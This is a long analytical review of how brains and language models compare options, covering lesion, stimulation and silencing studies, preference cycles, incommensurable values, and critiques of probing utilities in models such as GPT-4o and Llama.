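Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, compared option-wise and attribute-wise models using the same brain scans. They scanned 35 people in Munich during two tasks of 90 choices each. In one, participants chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as €3 today or €5 in 90 days. In the other, they chose between money for themselves or someone close and an equal split with a more distant person, such as €7.50 for themselves or €5 each for themselves and an acquaintance.

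In the option-wise model, a delay or social distance reduces the value of a reward according to the formula

value = amount / (1 + k × distance)

where k shows how steeply the person discounts. The strength of the preference depends on the difference between the two values. In the attribute-wise model, the strength of preference for the more distant option is

b_0 + b_1 × (difference in amount) + b_2 × (difference in distance)

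where b_1 and b_2 are the person's weights for the two differences, and b_0 is a constant that leans towards one side or the other. Both models assume that a stronger preference leads to a faster decision, so the researchers could fit them to response times as well as choices.

The models make different predictions when both payments are postponed equally. Under hyperbolic discounting with a k of 0.01 per day, €3 today is worth 3 and €5 in 90 days is worth 2.63, so the person takes the €3. Postponing both by 60 days lowers the values to 1.88 and 2.00, so the person switches to the €5. The attribute-wise model predicts no change, because the payments still differ by €2 and 90 days.

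However, if b_0 is zero, the attribute-wise model has fixed weights and is equivalent to a model that gives each option its own value. Better predictions from it would then show only that people treat delay as an additive term instead of discounting hyperbolically, not that they lack context-free values.

The constant changes this because it gives an option a bonus for being the later of the two. Suppose a person gives 1 point per euro, subtracts 0.02 points per day, and adds 1 point for the later option. This person prefers €4 in 80 days to €3 today by 1 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.4 points, and €5 in 160 days to €4 in 80 days by the same margin. But they prefer €3 today to €5 in 160 days by 0.2 points, so the preferences form a cycle. The Munich experiment could not reveal such a cycle because the later payment was always €5. Including the constant improved the model's fit, but the researchers treat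 it as part of the speed of the decision and do not discuss cycles.

When the researchers held back a tenth of the choices to test the models, the attribute-wise model predicted 80 per cent of the choices about delay, compared with 76 per cent for the option-wise model. For choices about sharing, the figures were 80 and 81 per cent, which did not differ significantly. The best-fitting model also varied from person to person.

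On the scans, activity in the same part of the striatum tracked the strength of preference under both the option-wise and attribute-wise models. The models' predictions were correlated, at 0.66 on average for delay and 0.47 for sharing, which helps explain the overlap. A researcher who tested only one model would have found apparent evidence in the striatum for that model's account, whether discounted values or attribute-wise comparison. Across the group, neither model explained striatal activity significantly better than the other.

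Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek then compared individuals. People whose choices fitted the attribute-wise model better also tended to have striatal activity that fitted it better, and the same was true of the option-wise model. The fit to choices and the fit to striatal activity correlated at 0.39 for delay and 0.44 for sharing. The researchers report this match only in the striatum, not in the vmPFC. They conclude that the striatum reflects whichever strategy a person uses.

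The striatum may instead respond to how strongly a person prefers one option, however the brain arrived at that preference. The model that describes someone's choices better will usually also predict the strength of their preferences better. It should therefore better explain activity in any region that responds to preference strength, or simply to how easy a choice is, even if the comparison took place elsewhere. The sharing result is also weaker because, when the researchers simulated people who used option-wise comparison in that task, their method could not identify which model had produced the choices.

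### Blocking dopamine

To look for a causal effect, Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek reanalysed choices from 56 volunteers who took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine D2 receptors, in one session and a placebo in another. For each session, they calculated how much better one model fitted than the other. The more a person's choices favoured one model under placebo, the further they shifted towards the other under the drug. The researchers infer that blocking dopamine weakens a person's usual strategy. Choices did not become more erratic under the drug, and in the delay task they became more consistent.

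This pattern could appear even if the drug did nothing, because the placebo score is used both to predict the change and to calculate it. If half the variation in scores comes from luck, someone who scored 10 points above average under placebo would score about 5 points above average in any other session, and would seem to have lost half of their preference for one strategy. Luck could easily matter in the delay task, where each session included only 20 choices.

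The researchers checked for this problem, known as regression to the mean, by testing whether the effect depended on which session came first. It did not, but regression to the mean would occur in either order because they selected the extreme scores from the placebo session each time. They acknowledge that formally ruling it out would have required a second placebo session. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that dopamine supports either kind of comparison.

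### What remains after damage to the vmPFC

If people choose using a value signal in the vmPFC, damage there should disrupt their choices. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with such damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. In 2011, Camille and colleagues found that people with vmPFC damage also violated GARP more often when choosing from budgets. These findings suggested that people need the vmPFC to choose consistently.

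Later evidence makes the effect look more modest. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, reviewed lesion studies and concluded that the effects on consistency and transitivity are small and do not always appear, and that patients can still make decisions readily. Results for other kinds of choice are also mixed. For example, some studies found that patients discounted delayed rewards more steeply, while others found no difference.

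Yu and colleagues also fitted the repeated choices with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until a person decides, and the results help to explain the extra cycles. The patients with ventromedial damage had noisier evidence than either comparison group, though the difference from healthy people was only just significant (p = 0.047). The rate at which the options' ranks pushed them towards a decision did not differ significantly. On the option-wise account, the patients' values still guided choice but fluctuated more.

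Yu and colleagues argue that the patients' transitive preferences don't fit the view that the vmPFC is the only region that can support value-based choice. If it were, patients with vmPFC damage would have to rely on rules or habits, which need not produce transitive preferences. They suggest that other regions, such as the striatum or the hippocampus, can compensate. They also suggest that the vmPFC might help people repeat their earlier choices, perhaps by remembering them, without computing value. More variable choices after damage therefore don't suffice to show that the region contained the values.

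The vmPFC may still be important in healthy people, even though the deficits were mild. Most of the patients in the studies that Messimeris and colleagues reviewed had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side might have compensated. In some patients, a slow-growing tumour had given the brain time to adapt before surgery.

Damage can even make choices less biased. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the outcome. Healthy people's bets depended partly on their previous bet, which should have been irrelevant, and the researchers report less bias after damage. This result fits better with the vmPFC helping to bring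 recent context into decisions than with it supplying only context-free values, because losing a context-free signal should not reduce the influence of context.

Damage to the vmPFC may matter most when attributes interact. Pelletier and Fellows reported in 2019 that patients with this damage had trouble choosing between unfamiliar objects whose value depended on a particular combination of attributes, but not when they could add up the value of each attribute separately. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that this could explain why patients make many choices normally but differ from healthy people in others.

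Comparing options one attribute at a time fails when the value of one attribute depends on another. Suppose a tenant wants a spare room for trumpet practice, but only if the walls are thick. If she is choosing between two flats that differ only in whether they have a spare room, she should give points for the room when both flats have thick walls and none when both have thin walls. No fixed number of points is right in both cases, so she has to consider each flat as a whole.

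If Pelletier and Fellows's result holds up, the vmPFC may be particularly important for choices that require valuing each option as a whole, while other regions can handle choices in which the values of the attributes add up. Those additive choices could be made either by valuing whole options or by comparing them attribute by attribute.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

Experimenters can intervene more precisely in animals. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues applied electric currents to the OFC of rhesus monkeys while they made choices. A low current increased the value of individual offers, as inferred from the monkeys' choices, and biased those choices in a predictable direction. A high current disrupted both the valuation and comparison of offers, making choices more variable.

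*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison of offer values without affecting the values themselves. This fits Padoa-Schioppa's earlier proposal that separate orbitofrontal neurons encode the values and the decision.

These experiments are the strongest evidence against the claim that value signals in the OFC merely accompany choice. Changing activity there changed what the monkeys chose, in the direction the researchers had predicted. This shows that the OFC can influence a choice, but a monkey might still choose normally without it. The experiments therefore don't establish Padoa-Schioppa's much broader conclusion, quoted by WashU Medicine, that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preference, including whom to marry.

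The results also do not show what the stimulated neurons encode. A current affects neurons near the electrode regardless of their function. If those neurons responded to separate attributes, as Perkins and Rich's recordings suggest, exciting them could make one drink seem sweeter and bias the choice just as a higher overall value would. An experimenter could test this by applying the current while a monkey looked at a single attribute and checking whether only that attribute had more influence on the choice.

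### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested whether rats need the medial OFC to choose between foods. They trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as bacon, banana and grape, shown as symbols on two touchscreens. The rats' choices revealed their exchange rates between flavours. The researchers had used a virus to make neurons in the medial OFC sensitive to light. In half of the trials, they used a laser to reduce these neurons' activity from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen.

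Silencing the medial OFC with the laser left the average exchange rate between flavours at about 1.65, and the researchers estimate that they would have detected a change of roughly a tenth. If the medial OFC assigned a value to each flavour, silencing it might have made the rats treat all flavours alike, which would have moved the rates towards one pellet for one. If silencing had instead added noise to the values, the rats' choices should have become more variable, but they did not do so significantly.

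The researchers then tested whether the exchange rates were consistent with one another. If a rat treats one bacon pellet as worth two banana pellets, and one banana pellet as worth 1.5 grape pellets, it should treat one bacon pellet as worth three grape pellets. This test is stricter than checking for preference cycles, because a rat could rank the flavours consistently and still have exchange rates that don't multiply correctly. Silencing the medial OFC did not significantly change this consistency across 15 sets of three flavours.

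This result is convincing only if the laser worked. In brain slices, light made the modified neurons fire less. When four of the rats had to press a lever more and more times for each pellet, they gave up sooner with the laser on, although they ate as much as usual when the food was free. A reviewer pointed out that these checks came after the choice experiment, when the virus had had more time to take effect. Gardner and colleagues replied that the choice tests had begun seven to eight weeks after the injections, and that the laser had no effect at any stage of the next eight weeks.

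The same laboratory had already silenced the lateral OFC in this task without affecting the rats' choices. Gardner and colleagues conclude that several brain circuits can support such choices in parallel, so no single circuit has to process every value. These results are evidence against a strong version of the common-currency account, in which one region computes the value of every option. They do not rule out a common currency that several regions share, or one outside the OFC. They also do not favor the attribute-wise account, because the rats could choose without attribute comparisons in the medial OFC.

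Other laboratories have found that silencing the OFC does affect choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing the lateral orbital area disrupted mice's choices and made them more variable. The paper describes this as direct evidence that economic decisions depend on the orbital cortex, though its authors acknowledge that they may also have silenced nearby areas that process smell, which the mice used to identify their options. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that inhibiting either the OFC or the dorsomedial striatum while rats evaluated cues for different drinks impaired their choices.

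These results conflict with those of Gardner and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. The experiments differed in species, cues, rewards and the method used to silence the neurons. The animals' experience with the task may also matter.

### Familiar choices and changed values

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose that the OFC represents the structure of a task, such as which events lead to which outcomes, and that value is only one part of it. They describe an experiment in which rats smelled two sequences of odours, with rewards at the same positions in both. OFC neurons distinguished the sequences even at positions where the odours were identical, so neither the current odour nor its value could explain the difference.

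On this view, a well-trained rat can make a familiar choice without the OFC but needs it to work out what an option is worth under new conditions. Zhou and colleagues tested this by feeding rats one of the flavours before a session. Silencing the lateral OFC left the rats' established preferences intact but disrupted the usual effect of the earlier feeding. In another experiment, rats chose between familiar flavours they had never been offered together, and those with a silenced OFC took longer to form a stable preference.

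People with vmPFC damage have a similar difficulty. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients keep choosing pictures associated with a food after eating their fill of it, and that studies consistently find that patients have problems when the values of familiar items change.

Hayden and Niv's account can explain why familiar choices survive when the OFC is silenced. A rat that has made the same choices for months could follow a learned policy and reconsider only when it no longer fits the rat's needs. But it would be hard to explain how separate policies for each pair of flavours produced exchange rates that multiply correctly, unless the rewards that shaped those policies were already on something close to a common scale. A value for each flavour, stored outside the OFC, would explain both the consistent exchange rates and why silencing the OFC had no effect.

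Neither the pre-feeding experiment nor the one with new pairs shows whether the rats compared whole options or separate attributes. A rat that has just eaten bacon pellets should want them less whether it gives each offer an overall value or compares flavour and number separately. It would be more informative to silence the OFC while rats chose between options whose attributes interact, like those in Pelletier and Fellows's experiment, because rats could not solve that task by comparing one attribute at a time.

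## What a preference cycle shows about the number of evaluators

Gardner and colleagues silenced rats' medial OFC with a laser, and the rats chose between foods as before. This suggests that several brain circuits can support the same choices. If each circuit can rank the foods without the others, a rat has several evaluators even though its choices are consistent. Three flatmates with consistent rankings can produce a preference cycle by voting, so a cycle may look like better evidence for several evaluators. To judge whether it is, one has to distinguish evaluators from attributes and comparison rules.

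### Attributes, evaluators and comparison rules

An attribute is a property of an option, such as a flat's rent. It is only an input, since a rent of €900 doesn't count for or against a flat until some process treats low rents as better than high ones. An evaluator can rank all the options on its own, so an agent with no other process would still choose consistently. A comparison rule, such as "take the larger flat unless the rents differ by €200 or more", turns the attributes of the options on offer into a choice. This rule can decide between any two of the tenant's flats, but it doesn't rank them, because its decisions form a cycle.

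The distinction is hard to see when a process uses only one attribute. "Take the cheaper flat" is a comparison rule, but it also ranks every flat by rent, so it qualifies as an evaluator. The distinction is clearer when two processes weigh the same attributes differently. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a university hiring a lecturer. An increase of one standard deviation in extraversion might improve a candidate's teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness by only 0.4. For research, conscientiousness might count for more. Each set of weights ranks all the candidates, so a selector who used both would have two attributes and two evaluators.

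### One rule or two in the Amsterdam experiment

In the Amsterdam experiment with gambles, Kalenscher and colleagues identified two brain regions using a single number for each pair of gambles, the weight of the prize minus the weight of the probability. Activity rose with this number in the posterior insula and fell with it in the posterior cingulate cortex, so it rose with the weight of the prize in the first region and with the weight of the probability in the second. Two competing evaluators, one ranking gambles by prize and the other by probability, could produce this pattern, but so could one rule whose weights shift from pair to pair.

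The insula's activity also changed in the wrong direction for a simple prize evaluator, falling as the gap between the prizes widened. Such an evaluator should produce a stronger preference for A over E, whose prizes are $100 apart, than for A over B, whose prizes are $25 apart. The gap also had no significant effect on the insula's activity in the control trials, although a prize evaluator could have made the choice alone when only the prizes differed. The insula's activity may instead reflect how much the prize counts in the current pair, which is part of a comparison rule.

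The weight given to the prize could also reflect how much influence a prize evaluator has, but then another process must reduce that influence as the gap between the gambles widens. If two evaluators only ranked the gambles and their influence stayed fixed, the more influential one would determine every choice, and the choices would be consistent. The cycle therefore comes from the shift in influence, and the same shift between two attributes instead of two evaluators would also produce it.

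Activity in individual trials might be more informative. For this analysis, Kalenscher and colleagues pooled trials in which participants chose the gamble with the larger prize with trials in which they chose the safer one, so their results don't show whether the insula was more active when the same person chose the larger prize from the same pair. If activity in the two regions varied independently from trial to trial, and each region predicted its own kind of choice, that would be some evidence for two processes. If activity in one region always fell as activity in the other rose, either a single shifting weight or two evaluators that inhibit each other could explain it.

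### Taking turns and voting

Several evaluators can produce very different choices depending on how the agent combines their rankings. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments, here called A, B and C:

| Evaluator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A | B | C |
| Rent | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Suppose the agent picks an evaluator at random to make each choice. Location and size both rank A above B, so the agent chooses A over B two-thirds of the time. It chooses B over C equally often, because of location and rent, and C over A equally often, because of rent and size. These majority preferences form a cycle, and the three probabilities add up to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows.

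Now suppose the evaluators vote on every pair. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The agent makes these choices every time, so their probabilities add up to 3.

The order of the choices can show how often the agent switches evaluators. If the agent picks an evaluator at random for every choice, a single pass through the three pairs forms a cycle a third of the time, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. If one evaluator makes every choice in a pass, no pass ever contains a cycle, but over many passes the agent would still choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

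Evaluators' mistakes can make voting hard to distinguish from random turn-taking. If each evaluator votes against its own ranking 20 per cent of the time, A beats B in about 70 per cent of votes, and the three probabilities add up to 2.11. At 25 per cent, the sum falls to 1.97, which random turn-taking could also produce.

Voting usually produces no cycle. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three evaluators can have 216 combinations of rankings, and only 12 of these lead to a cycle. Consistent choices therefore do not show that an agent has only one evaluator.

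Voting also cannot produce a cycle when the options lie along a line and each evaluator has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. No evaluator then ranks the middle one of any three options last, whereas in the table each apartment comes last once. The Amsterdam gambles lie along such a line, from the richest to the safest. Evaluators that each have a favourite level of risk could disagree about these gambles, but their majority votes would not form a cycle.

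### The largest possible sum

The table shows the largest possible value of P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) for each way of choosing.

| How the agent chooses | Largest sum | Can it produce a majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| One context-free value with noise | 2 | Yes, with noise like that of the three dice |
| One ranking, with mistakes in fewer than half of the choices from each pair | Just under 2.5 | No |
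| One value that depends on the pair | 3 | Yes |
| Linear attribute comparison without noise | 2 | No |
| Non-linear attribute comparison | 3 | Yes |
| Several rankings taking turns at random | 2 | Yes |
| Several rankings taking turns according to the pair | 3 | Yes |
| Several rankings settled by majority vote | 3 | Yes |

The limit of 2 for a noisy value comes from the triangle inequality. The limit of 2.5 applies when mistakes depend on the pair. Someone who ranks A above B above C could always choose A over B and B over C, but choose C over A in almost half of the trials. The sum would then be close to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

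Two rankings are enough to make the three choice probabilities sum to 3 if the pair of gambles on offer determines which evaluator chooses. Suppose that one evaluator ranks the Amsterdam gambles by prize and chooses between neighbouring gambles, while another ranks them by probability and chooses between gambles further apart. The agent then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A every time. A person with no evaluators who applied a threshold to the difference in probability would make the same choices, so the two could not be distinguished however often the choices were repeated.

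A sum reliably above 2 therefore rules out both a noisy context-free value, which is the simplest account with one evaluator, and random turn-taking, which is the simplest account with several. More complicated versions of both accounts remain possible. A majority cycle with a lower sum is even less informative, because noise in a single value, random turn-taking and error-prone voting can all produce it.

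A single ranking with occasional mistakes cannot explain the Amsterdam participant whose choices added up to 2.75. Voting among evaluators is also unlikely, unless they ranked the gambles in an order that made little sense in terms of risk. The remaining explanations all involve a process that works differently for different pairs of gambles. That process could choose between evaluators, adjust the weights of attributes, or change the value of each gamble.

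### From a cycle to several evaluators

The argument that a cycle reveals several evaluators has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent's choices form a genuine cycle.
2. A single ranking cannot produce a cycle.
3. Every choice follows the ranking of some evaluator.
4. Each evaluator keeps the same ranking from one choice to the next.
5. Therefore the agent has at least two evaluators.

Researchers often have too little evidence for the first premise. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argue that a claim of intransitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Amsterdam choices and found strong evidence against both kinds of transitive preference for only about eight of 30 people. The premise can still be true of some people, and of the worms whose preferences among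 three odours formed a cycle.

The second premise is true only if the agent makes no mistakes, so the argument needs repeated choices.

Even with perfect data, the argument fails at its third premise. Neither the threshold rule nor the tenant's scoring table needs an evaluator. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that underlying values can form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who bets on the winner of each pair of moves will back rock against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock. These bets form a cycle because the value of betting on a move depends on the move it faces, even though the bettor has one aim, counts everything in money and makes no errors.

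The fourth premise fails when a single evaluator's values fluctuate like the three dice.

If an agent repeats a preference cycle without error, it cannot be choosing whichever option has the higher fixed, menu-invariant value. This does not show that it has several evaluators, because one could also describe its choice process as a single evaluator whose ranking depends on the pair, or say that it has no evaluator in the strict sense.

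### Incommensurable values

Walasek and Brown reason in the opposite direction, from several standards of value to inconsistent choice. They argue that people compare options only by a "covering value", a standard specific to a context, such as research ability or teaching ability, and that there is no higher scale for comparing the standards themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this lack of a common scale, called incommensurability, from incomparability. Liberty and equality are incommensurable if no common measure covers both, while careers in law and philosophy are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

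In Walasek and Brown's example, one candidate for a university post has an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. A selector can rank the candidates on research and on teaching, but without a shared scale she cannot say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. She can still choose by one standard alone or count how many standards favour each candidate, because both methods use only the rankings.

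This is why Walasek and Brown turn to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a complete and transitive ranking while also meeting three conditions:

- If every ranking puts one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of two options does not depend on where the rankings place a third.
- No single ranking decides every pair regardless of the others.

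Incommensurable standards make preference cycles possible but not inevitable, so Walasek and Brown go too far in concluding that intransitive choices and preference reversals are unavoidable when people rely on ranks. A tenant who always takes the cheapest flat chooses consistently and breaks only the last condition, which rules out a dictator. That condition is appealing for a society, but there is no obvious reason why a mind must meet it.

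Walasek and Brown think only one standard usually matters in an everyday choice, which would explain why cycles are uncommon. They cite experiments in which people compared apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When the researchers allowed the answer "cannot compare", people gave it almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This suggests that people distinguish equal options from options they cannot compare, but it doesn't show whether a finer common scale would have let them rank the apartments. Walasek and Brown exclude gambles from their argument, so the Amsterdam results neither support nor refute it.

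### The dispute over the neural evidence

Walasek and Brown accept that activity in the vmPFC, the OFC and the striatum varies with how much people like rewards. But they argue that this activity might reflect how well an option meets whichever standard is relevant at the time, or come from a rule that never calculates overall value. Their main example of such a rule is a heuristic that Piantadosi and Hayden described in 2015, in which people choose by the attribute that varies most between the options.

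Suppose one flat scores 9 for size and 5 for light, and another scores 3 and 7. The scores differ more for size than for light, so the heuristic selects the larger flat. Adding the scores also favours it, by 14 to 10. With two attributes on the same scale, the two methods always agree, because the flat with the larger single advantage also has the higher total. A researcher could therefore infer overall values from the choices and find brain activity that correlates with them, even if the person never added the scores.

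The best reply to this example is Padoa-Schioppa's (2015) commentary, *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions*, which has the same title as the paper it discusses. He objects that the heuristic fails for goods that differ in kind, which people and animals choose between all the time. To decide whether two flats differ more in size or in rent, a tenant has to compare square metres with euros, which requires the common scale that the heuristic was supposed to avoid. Walasek and Brown quote this objection to show that incommensurable goods are difficult for economists, but it also undermines their example. The objection does not affect rules that consider attributes in a fixed order, since these never compare one attribute with another.

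Single-neuron recordings provide another reply. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz had monkeys choose between bundles of two juices. Some OFC neurons responded equally to bundles that contained different amounts of each juice but were equally attractive to the monkey. Others encoded the two juices separately. An agent that only counted rankings would not need the combined signal.

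Walasek and Brown could answer that both juices are judged by one standard, such as how pleasant a drink is, and their theory allows trade-offs within a standard. Money and attractive faces have less in common, yet vmPFC activity tracked the rate at which people traded one for the other. One could still suppose the experiment gave participants a temporary standard covering both. But if every successful trade-off counts as proof of a shared standard, it is hard to see what brain evidence could count against the theory.

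Eleonora Viganò and Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of research. In *Moral and Vocational Dilemmas Meet the Common Currency Hypothesis* (University of Zurich), they argue that neural findings undermine the view that people cannot compare moral considerations the way they compare economic goods. They may be right about how people decide, but it would not follow that liberty and equality have a common measure. A brain that has to reach a decision might convert them into one unit without any good reason for the exchange rate it uses.

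### Measurements that would separate the remaining explanations

If an agent's choice probabilities around a three-option cycle add up to more than 2, researchers need evidence from inside the agent to explain why. They could start with an animal whose choices form a cycle and record its neural response to option A when A is paired with B, and again when A is paired with C. If the response changes enough to reverse A's rank, the value the agent assigns to A depends on the other option in the pair. If the response to each option stays the same across pairs and the choices still form a cycle, the cycle must arise in a later step or in a process that does not use those responses.

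Distinguishing turn-taking from voting requires recordings of many neurons in single trials. If evaluators take turns, one ranking should dominate the activity in each trial and match the choice. If they vote, the activity should also reflect the ranking of the evaluator that lost. Most brain scans provide averages over many trials, which would mix the rankings in both cases.

Even a clear signal that favours the losing option may represent an attribute rather than an evaluator's output. When someone takes gamble C over A, neurons that encode prize size should still respond more to A, whether or not they belong to an evaluator. Researchers could test whether they do by silencing them. In the lecturer example, a selector without the teaching evaluator would still trade extraversion against conscientiousness at the rate that suits research, consistently across all pairs of candidates, whereas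 a selector without the extraversion signal would ignore extraversion. The test wouldn't work with the Amsterdam gambles, because each supposed evaluator would use only one attribute, and silencing the evaluator would have the same effect as removing that attribute.

Iwanir and colleagues came closest to such a test, with the worms whose attraction to trimethylthiazole turned into repulsion when diacetyl was in the background. Worms with defective AWC neurons showed the same reversal, so it does not require these neurons. Worms with defective AWA neurons were repelled by trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl. In a normal worm, the AWA neurons therefore seem to produce an attraction that outweighs a repulsion produced by other neurons.

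The researchers then tested worms that lacked only the receptor with which AWA neurons detect diacetyl. These worms remained attracted to trimethylthiazole in the presence of diacetyl. They no longer showed the reversal, even though they still had both the attraction and the repulsion, which could be counted as two separate processes. The cycle therefore probably arises because diacetyl changes how a single type of sensory neuron responds to trimethylthiazole, which makes the attraction of one odour depend on the other.

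## What the dispute implies for reading preferences inside AI models

To find out where the worms' preference cycle came from, Iwanir and colleagues needed worms that lacked a particular receptor. Experiments are easier on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict and write text. A researcher can read or change the activity of any unit, and can repeat the same choice a thousand times without earlier answers affecting later ones. It is still hard to tell whether activity that correlates with the model's choices represents a value, and whether that activity helps produce the choices.

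### From choices to a direction

Researchers usually begin by asking the model to choose between many pairs of options. They fit a utility to each option, so that options with higher utilities win more often. Then they show the model one option at a time and record its internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, often several thousand. A linear probe predicts an option's utility from this list:

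utility ≈ w_1 × h_1 + w_2 × h_2 + … + w_n × h_n + b

Here h_1 to h_n are the numbers, and the researchers choose the weights w_1 to w_n and the constant b that best reproduce the fitted utilities. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. Finally, the researchers push the activity along this direction while the model chooses (they call this steering) and check whether its choices change.

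| Step | Counterpart in brain research | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Fit utilities to choices | Work out a monkey's exchange rate between juices | Anything that influences choices enters the inferred value |
| Train a probe | Relate neurons or brain scans to the inferred value | Activity may represent what an option is, or how important it is, rather than how good it is |
| Steer along the probe's direction | Apply a current to the OFC | The intervention may change a single attribute, or disrupt the choice |

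The second confound is serious because a probe with several thousand weights can usually reproduce any set of utilities for 500 options, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on options they left out of training. But it could pass this test by recognising topics, for example if the model usually prefers good news about health to household objects.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the first two steps to 23 language models of many sizes, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then presented the outcomes in pairs and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used about 9,000 of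 the 124,750 possible pairs to fit the utilities.

They used a random utility model in which every outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Because the noise is symmetrical, this utility model cannot represent a majority cycle, so it would fit poorly if a language model's choices contained many of them. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of the pairs held out from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit tended to be better for language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76.

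Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues write that the rate fell below 1 per cent for the largest ones. They give the logarithm of GPT-4o's rate as −1.61, which corresponds to a rate of about 2.5 per cent if the base is 10, as on the plot in the paper's first version. On the same scale, the simulated random model had a rate of about 33 per cent. Coin tosses would give 25 per cent, so the measure may treat ties unusually.

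If GPT-4o had departed from a single ranking in a random 8 per cent of pairs, about 7 per cent of sets of three outcomes would have formed cycles. The observed share was lower, which suggests that most departures involved outcomes with similar utilities, as noise in a single value would produce, or that some of the 8 per cent came from errors in the fitted utilities.

A low rate of cycles in arbitrary sets of three options is weak evidence against attribute-by-attribute comparison. The worms' rate was about 3 per cent, yet they had one cycle that held up over many repetitions. Tversky warned that cycles are hard to find unless the experimenter designs options to produce them. Arbitrary options, such as a kayak and a fall in poverty, also share few attributes that a model could compare one by one.

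*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models with more suitable options, including Tversky's own gambles. It found few violations, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the choice model in which each choice follows a newly drawn ranking. Violations were most common when the prompt gave the chances of winning as percentages. Tversky had shown the chances on a disc, and a model that reads exact numbers may have less reason to ignore a small gap between them.

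For the second step, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean utility and noise from the model's activity. The probes' accuracy was near chance in Llama-3.2-1B and higher in Llama-3.1-8B. It was highest in Llama-3.3-70B, where it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to choices. The researchers conclude that the larger models contain representations of utility.

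These probes scored each outcome on its own, so the scores could not depend on an alternative. They show that a large model's activity contains enough information to rank the outcomes, but not that the model retrieves these values when it is given two outcomes together. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so a model could represent that most people prefer $5,000 to a mug without using this to choose.

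Mazeika and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B's choices by retraining it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. But retraining alters much of the network at once, so it does not test whether the direction a probe finds affects choices.

### Forced choices and the order of the options

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. This bias can look like a preference cycle. A model that ignores the content and always picks the first option will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X if the prompts list each pair in that order. The probabilities of these three choices then add up to 3.

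Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by presenting each pair of options in both orders and averaging the answers, so a model that always picks "A" is counted as evenly split. They argue that models pick the same letter in both orders to express indifference. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

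The improvement in accuracy would occur even if the order effect were an ordinary bias, because removing any influence unrelated to the options makes the rest easier to predict. The example with the car is also ambiguous. Suppose the model chooses the first option whenever

v(first) − v(second) + bias > 0

The bias then decides the choice whenever it is larger than the difference in value. A researcher would see the same answers whether the model was indifferent or had a weak preference that the bias concealed.

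Forcing a model to choose may also exaggerate its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with two rating scales. A four-point scale without a neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries, but a five-point scale that let the model value lives equally produced much more uniform scores.

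The result shows that a preference order recovered from forced choices can depend heavily on not offering a neutral answer. Choosing the neutral answer doesn't establish what the model values, since training may have made that answer the most acceptable.
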